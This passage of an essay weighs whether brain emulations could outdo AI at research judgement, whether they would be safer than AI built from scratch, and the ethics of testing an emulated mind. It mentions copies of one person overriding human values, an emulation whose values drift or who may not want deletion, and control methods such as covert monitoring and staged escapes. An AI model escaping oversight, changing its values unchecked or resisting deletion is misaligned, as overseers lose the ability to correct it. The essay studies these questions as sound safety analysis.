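These comparisons don't matter for work that AI does badly. The best case for emulated labour is therefore a task where human judgement is very valuable and still better than AI's. Choosing which research to do is a good candidate. Suppose an emulated scientist directs a $10 billion research budget. She would cost about $350 million a year to run, so she would pay for herself if her choices made the research 4% more valuable.

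Some evidence suggests that people still have an advantage here. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often each model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers did. They estimated that human researchers would match those preferences 77% of the time, while the model Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's score is only weak evidence that it can do better than chance.

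*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human research communities went on to do. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions a community was working on, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave them lower marks than human papers, especially for chance of success. AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weak rather than opportunities people had missed.

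Hall and Myers found almost the opposite in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. So people still seem to be better at some part of research judgement, though which part may depend on the field or the test.

These tests measure agreement with people, which weakens them as evidence for a lasting human lead. In TASTE, the right answer is whichever proposal experienced researchers preferred, and nobody carried out both proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. IdeaTaste scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people chose to do.

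AI does better when the outcome is measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the best AI methods beat theirs. The agents did no better when they started from the human ideas. However, the agents could try a method, see the score and try again, which is not possible when choosing a research programme that will take years.

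AI's judgement about experiments may also be improving quickly. Hall and Myers cite analyses of "experimental research taste" that put AI above a human expert baseline. According to these analyses, its ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025.

Any advantage humans still have over AI would first be a reason to hire living researchers, who cost $200 an hour, or perhaps a few thousand for the very best, and don't need their brains scanned. An emulated researcher would be worth the extra money only if very few people had the necessary judgement and an employer needed more of them than exist. The employer could then run copies of one such person, at $40,000 an hour for each copy.

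The lead would also have to last until emulation arrives, which on Schons's schedule means about twenty more years of AI progress. It is hard to see why a human lead in research judgement would last that long when leads in so many other skills have not. AI may learn judgement more slowly because good feedback is scarce, but developers can collect records of which projects succeeded, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

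Emulation could arrive much sooner if AI transforms neuroscience. But somebody would have to decide which experiments to run on neurons, which molecules to look for in the scan, and when a mouse emulation was good enough to risk a human brain. If AI made those decisions well, it would already have the judgement expected to make emulated researchers valuable. If people made them, AI might still lack that judgement, but the same people would be available for other work. Employers might still pay extra for decisions by a particular person they trusted, but the reason would be her values rather than her skill.

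## 2010 to 2026: whether emulated people would be safer than other AI

An emulated person would start with the values of the scanned original, so an accurate copy of a decent person would start out decent. People who build AI from scratch have to work out what it should want and then make it want that, a problem known as alignment. An emulation's human limits may also make it safer, because they come with a kind of mind that people already know how to live with.

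### The wish for emulation to come first

The idea that emulation would be safer appealed early to people who worried about AI. In an informal poll at a workshop linked to the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*).

In 2010 an online essayist argued that emulated people would be safer than other AI by comparing two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of their best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. The essayist thought the second world could survive more kinds of mistake. If a few of the uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the others could stop them.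 Ordinary people would also understand the danger of uploading a sociopath, but few can judge whether an AI's goals are safe.

A commenter added that AI developers can trade safety for speed, because a system with badly chosen goals may still be very capable. The commenter argued that an emulation that works at all probably has most of the original person's motives, so its makers would gain less by neglecting safety.

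The essayist's thousand uploads offer protection only because they are different people. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse such power. Among a thousand different people, about ten would, and the other 990 might contain them. With a thousand copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that none would abuse it and a 1% chance that all of them would. Hanson's economy, in which employers copy a few hundred of the most productive people, is closer to the second case. Shulman warned in 2010 that groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group could override human values, though he thought they might also help solve global coordination problems. A fault in the brain model would affect all thousand uploads, however carefully they were chosen.

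Few people expected emulation to be the last step. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, accepted that emulated researchers would go on to build AGI unless the world somehow stopped the research for good. She thought emulations would probably make that step safer, largely because they would have more time. A project with a four-year lead, about what the United States had over the next country in building a nuclear bomb, could run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, giving them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up.

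This argument looks much weaker now. At five times human speed, the highest speed forecast in the 2026 memo, a four-year lead would give the researchers 20 subjective years. More copies would help only with work that the researchers could divide up.

Salamon was least sure whether anybody could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these would also help people build brain-inspired AI. Her colleagues at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the same worry. They agreed with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute that it would probably be better if emulation arrived first. But after more than ten hours of discussion, most of the Singularity Institute's staff and a few others tentatively concluded that people should not try to speed it up. Opinion at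 the Future of Humanity Institute leaned weakly towards speeding it up. By 2014, according to that institute's project manager, the consensus there was to slow down all kinds of AI research.

### Eth's comparison of three routes

The best argument against putting emulation first came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. De novo AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulation, because the structure of the human brain limits what an emulation can do. People will therefore build de novo AI sooner or later. If emulation comes first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of the one it would face if de novo AI came first and went well.

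Eth agreed in 2017 that the arrival of de novo AI would be the more dangerous of the two transitions, but thought emulated people would make it safer. Eth expected public debate to favour uploading people who were both clever and ethical, and suggested that psychiatrists could screen them for antisocial tendencies. An unsafe emulation would also be easier to stop, Eth argued, because human-level intelligence had not enabled any of the world's seven billion people to take it over, and the brain's messy structure would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. Emulated people could also provide much more of the example behaviour and feedback from which an AI might learn human values.

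A little algebra shows what Eth's argument needs. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in disaster, *a* the chance that de novo AI does so if only living people prepare for it, and *a′* the chance if emulated people help. Putting emulation first is safer when

(1 − e)(1 − a′) > 1 − a

With invented values of 30% for *a* and 5% for *e*, *a′* would have to be below about 26% to justify the extra transition. So if emulation were fairly safe, emulated researchers would not need to be exceptionally good at safety work.

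But an attempt at emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead, which both Bostrom and Eth consider the most dangerous of the three routes. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than de novo AI, so it would be harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a person. Eth plots the expected safety of AI against its similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more brain-like, then rises steeply for a close copy.

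Let *p* be the chance that the attempt leads to brain-inspired AI, and *n* the chance that such AI ends in disaster. The attempt improves on de novo AI when

p(1 − n) + (1 − p)(1 − e)(1 − a′) > 1 − a

If *n* is 50% and *a′* is 15%, and the other numbers stay the same, the attempt does more harm than good once *p* exceeds about 35%. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely emulation research is to produce something other than an emulation.

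Eth therefore wanted to speed up only technologies that favour emulation over brain-inspired AI. He chose nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that could record activity inside living brains at the scale of a synapse. He reasoned that emulation needs more knowledge of details than brain-inspired AI, which needs more understanding of concepts. This distinction may not hold in practice, because someone looking for the brain's general principles would want the same recordings.

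Eth also saw that competition could undermine his plan. If employers chose whom to upload, they would select for profit rather than ethics. Firms racing to build de novo AI might also treat safeguards as optional.

One of his reasons for preferring emulation has weakened since 2017. He asked how anyone could specify values such as fairness or happiness in a way that a machine would understand. Language models have since learnt a lot about what people mean by such words from text. It is still hard to make sure that an AI acts on those values, including when nobody is checking.

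### A race that emulation was losing

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether they could speed up emulation enough to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It adds that the strategy would work only if AGI did not arrive very soon and a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly without creating other dangers.

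The participants disagreed about how far behind they were. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome spoke of uploading a human brain within five years. He thought the scan would take less than a year and cost under $100 million, about a thousandth of what Schons later extrapolated for the first human map. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on alignment, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

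The participants voted on which projects to support, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. These were only seed grants, but the field had far less money than it would need to overtake AI. A year later, Foresight Institute brought 60 experts together in Berkeley and widened the subject to include brain-computer interfaces, which connect a living brain to a machine without copying it.

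### Copying people whom others trust

Supporters have proposed three ways to use an emulation's human values. The simplest is to scan trustworthy people and run copies of them to supervise AI systems or do safety research during the most dangerous years.

One objection is that people are not reliably trustworthy, and power often makes them worse. Evolution may have favoured minds that are good at gaining and exploiting power. A copied person would have unusual opportunities to do both, since she could multiply herself and perhaps alter her own mind. Her record of good behaviour before she was copied might not predict how she would use these abilities, because she didn't have them then.

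Supporters can reply that the alternative is AI, which may be worse, and that institutions already manage untrustworthy people by having them check one another. According to the 2026 memo, however, a copied person would probably not be more trustworthy than a well-designed AI system. Developers can inspect a language model's internal states, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing it than into an emulation. They could also record every simulated neuron in an emulation, but they would have less practice interpreting the recordings.

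Errors in the copy are a more serious problem. The memo compares slightly wrong learning rules to the effects of a drug, and suggests that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Testers would notice drunkenness, but they could easily miss a subtler change, such as a copy who remembered all her promises and felt a little less guilt about breaking them. Because the scan destroys the brain, they could not compare her with the original and would have to rely on old records and her friends' opinions.

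The psychiatric screening that Eth counted on might not catch such errors either, because psychiatrists developed their methods for living patients, whose brains may go wrong in different ways than a computer model does.

As with research judgement, the same people could instead do the work while alive, with AI to help them, at a tiny fraction of the plan's cost.

### Improving one person, or studying her

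A more ambitious plan is to start with an accurate copy of a person and make her more intelligent in small steps, so that her values carry over into a superhuman mind. After every step, someone has to check that her values are intact. A change large enough to make someone superhuman could alter her character far more than a drug does. According to the memo, such changes would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure the developers chose. Salamon, who thought emulations would probably help, also warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

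One commenter on the 2010 essay argued that raising an upload's intelligence without affecting what she wants would first require a good theory of what it is to want something. Anyone with such a theory would be well on the way to aligning an AI built from scratch. Bostrom's panel of unaltered copies is meant to work without the theory, but its members would have to judge minds cleverer than their own.

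The least demanding plan is to use an emulation as a model of human values that other AI can consult. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute suggested telling an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would advise after thinking for a thousand subjective years. An emulation running at five times human speed would take two centuries to do that, so in practice the AI would have to predict the person's advice. It would need the emulation less as its predictions improved.

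Researchers can also learn what people value in easier ways, by interviewing living people, running experiments with them, or studying language models, which have learned from a great deal of moral reasoning in human writing. But only an emulation would let researchers return a person to the same starting state, give her the same arguments in a different order, and see whether she still reached the same conclusion. This would help separate her considered values from conclusions that depend on how she happened to reach them.

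But one person's conclusions would not represent everyone's. Eth suggested uploading people from diverse cultures, who might together work out something like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The group would be more representative, but uploading it would require many more scans.

### The need for a halt

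Whichever plan its supporters choose, emulation has to arrive before AI built from scratch can beat top experts at nearly everything. After that, an emulated adviser will come too late to help people make the most important decisions about that AI. According to the memo, emulation is therefore most likely to help if governments agree to stop developing more advanced AI and the halt lasts long enough for someone to finish an emulation.

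The memo tries to calculate how much early funding would help. Suppose a halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and work done beforehand saves Δ months. That work makes a difference only if the halt lasts for *T* months but would have collapsed during the next Δ, which has a probability of

e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The memo uses a *T* of 12 months and a guess that $100 million spent now would save about 0.3 of a month. The probability peaks at only 0.9%, when halts last a year on average. The money is less likely to matter if the halt is much more stable, because emulation arrives in time anyway, or much less stable, because emulation arrives too late even with the money.

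To allow for less favourable timing, the memo lowers this figure to 0.3%. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that both emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a halt, and assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On these assumptions, spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

All of these figures are guesses, and the 12 months may be the most important. That figure is based on the assumption that AI capable of transforming neuroscience already exists when the halt begins, and that this AI would quickly redo most of people's earlier work. If governments stopped AI sooner, emulation would take decades, so early funding would save much more time. But the halt would also have to last for decades, and living researchers could use that time to work on alignment without emulating anyone.

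### Whether the research itself is dangerous

A critic of emulation research argues that it would probably do harm, even though a finished emulation would be very valuable. The critic fears that researchers will learn to copy some of what makes the brain intelligent long before they can copy a whole person, and that AI companies will use those parts to build more powerful systems without human values. On this view, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be bad, and most projects that made any progress would end up in that range.

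The critic uses "partial brain emulation" broadly, to include a model of a piece of cortex or even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. The emulation need not think or speak. The critic's concern is whether it reveals how brains learn. A model with fixed synapses would be fairly safe but of little use, because a person who can think for only a minute has few advantages over a language model.

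The critic thinks researchers could not copy a brain without learning something dangerous, though Hanson's argument about porting seems to allow it. They would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain first, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one. Keeping the project secret for the many years it would take also seems implausible.

Shortcuts would make the problem worse. At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed to "upload" a mouse for about $10 million by filming its whole life, training an artificial network on the recordings and checking the result against a scan of its brain. Machine learning would fill in whatever neuroscientists did not understand. The critic objects that such training finds something that works, which may not be what the brain does. A human version might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then diverge as it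 learnt in an inhuman way. It would be capable, but people would have lost their reason to trust it. If so, the commenter of 2010 was too optimistic in thinking that any working emulation must have motives close to a human's.

The critic concedes that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to brain emulation's limited progress. There is demand for such ideas. The critic reports that a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says the company hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

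The likelihood of spillover remains hard to judge. Armstrong reported that the more neurobiology the people he knew understood, the harder they thought it would be to get brain-inspired AI from a partial emulation. The 2026 memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That estimate averages over many projects that would achieve little, so it does not refute the critic, who is worried about the rare project that nearly succeeds.

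Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate people would probably be harmful by default, but he makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, the cortex, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers might want to copy. Thousands of small studies have already examined typical pieces of cortex, so he does not expect a map of the whole brain to reveal much more about how such a piece works.

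The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, produces innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. It consists of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a different function. Neuroscientists carefully describe about ten more groups each year, so describing 3,000 would take three centuries. A complete wiring map would not show which group produces compassion, but it could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

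Byrnes thinks this knowledge would help alignment far more than it would speed up AI. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Developers work hard on better ways to maximise the reward because that makes their systems more capable, but they have much less reason to ask which reward would make a system kind. If nobody studies human drives to find out, AGI may arrive before anyone knows the answer.

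The critic does not strongly object to connectomics alone but doubts that it would solve the problem. Work that avoids the central questions about intelligence may be safe for that reason, but it may also be unable to show whether a mind that can rewrite itself would keep its good intentions. Byrnes thinks requiring such proof sets the standard too high, since people hand the world over to their children without proof that the children's values will never change. He would settle for an AI with a good disposition.

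They also disagree about how much risk to accept. The critic distrusts any promise of a lot of safety in return for a little progress towards AGI, because many researchers have made such promises and the critic thinks the results have been bad. Byrnes thinks people should judge each proposal on its merits, giving heavy but not infinite weight to the harm of speeding up AI. Their different views on delaying AGI underlie this disagreement. The critic hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could hold AGI back for a considerable time. Byrnes expects basic AI research to continue somewhere, so he wants to prepare for it.

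Byrnes makes a good case for studying human drives and borrowing from the brain, but that requires a map of the circuits people share, not a running copy of a person. The critic's warning applies most strongly during a long halt to other AI, the one situation where emulation might otherwise help. Partial emulations will hardly speed up AGI if it is only a year or two away, but if governments have banned larger AI models, a learning method taken from the brain could let someone get round the ban.

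### Making Emma safe

Testing an emulated person thoroughly enough to trust her could mean treating her very badly. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explores this problem through a story about an emulation called Emma. In the story, AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than GPT-7. The ban does not cover emulation, which by 2080 looks like the best route to AGI. A non-profit called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

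Emma begins as a rough average of all those brains. She needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thoughts resemble dreams or psychosis, and about another million before they make consistent sense. OpenMind then spends about ten million subjective years (just under two calendar years) testing her and adjusting her goals. The table lists some of its methods.

| What OpenMind does to make Emma safe | What this would be if done to a living person |
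|---|---|
| Deletes versions of her during testing | Killing people who pose no immediate threat |
| Causes stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts | Inflicting suffering |
| Lets her believe she has escaped, to see what she does | Deception |
| Erases beliefs and goals that conflict with the company's | Brainwashing |
| Monitors her thoughts without her knowledge | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a secure laboratory | Imprisonment |
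| Limits her abilities, including her ability to change her own values | Stunting her development |

Bradley and Saad add three more wrongs: creating her for the company's purposes while knowing what she will go through, selling her work without paying her, and denying her a vote or any property. They argue that many of these methods are standard ways to make AI safe, and that each would seriously wrong someone who matters morally. They do not predict that a real emulation would suffer all ten wrongs.

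OpenMind could answer that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would not exist without the tests. Bradley and Saad reply that doing someone a favour does not give you the right to harm her. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that getting a colleague a pay rise does not entitle you to punch her on the nose. A pleasant life for the final Emma also cannot make up for what happened to the versions that OpenMind deleted, since they were different people. The company could also plead self-defence, but it created the danger itself.

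An accurate copy of one trusted adult would need much less of this treatment. She would start with a working mind and a settled character, and she could have agreed to some tests before the scan. But her employer would still need to know whether an error in the model had changed her, and the most informative tests would involve watching her when she thought nobody was. It is also doubtful that the original woman can consent for a future copy, who may not want to be deleted. Bradley and Saad say that the copy's agreement counts for little if the employer alters her until she agrees.

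This problem is clearest with emulations. At the 2023 workshop, Robert Long described them as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to people. That similarity makes an emulated person seem trustworthy, but it also gives her the strongest claim to decent treatment. Developers who test a language model can at least doubt that it has feelings to hurt. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to future versions of such models, so developers may not be able to rely on that doubt for long.

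Treating emulated workers decently would mean giving them pay, privacy and the right to quit. An employer could wipe a worker's memory whenever she got tired, as in Shulman's proposal, only if she freely agreed. A safety team could not delete a supervisor for starting to question her instructions.

Voting would be harder to arrange. If every copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could win an election by making many copies of a supporter. If all the copies of one person shared one vote, a million people with separate lives and interests would together have as much say as one biological human.
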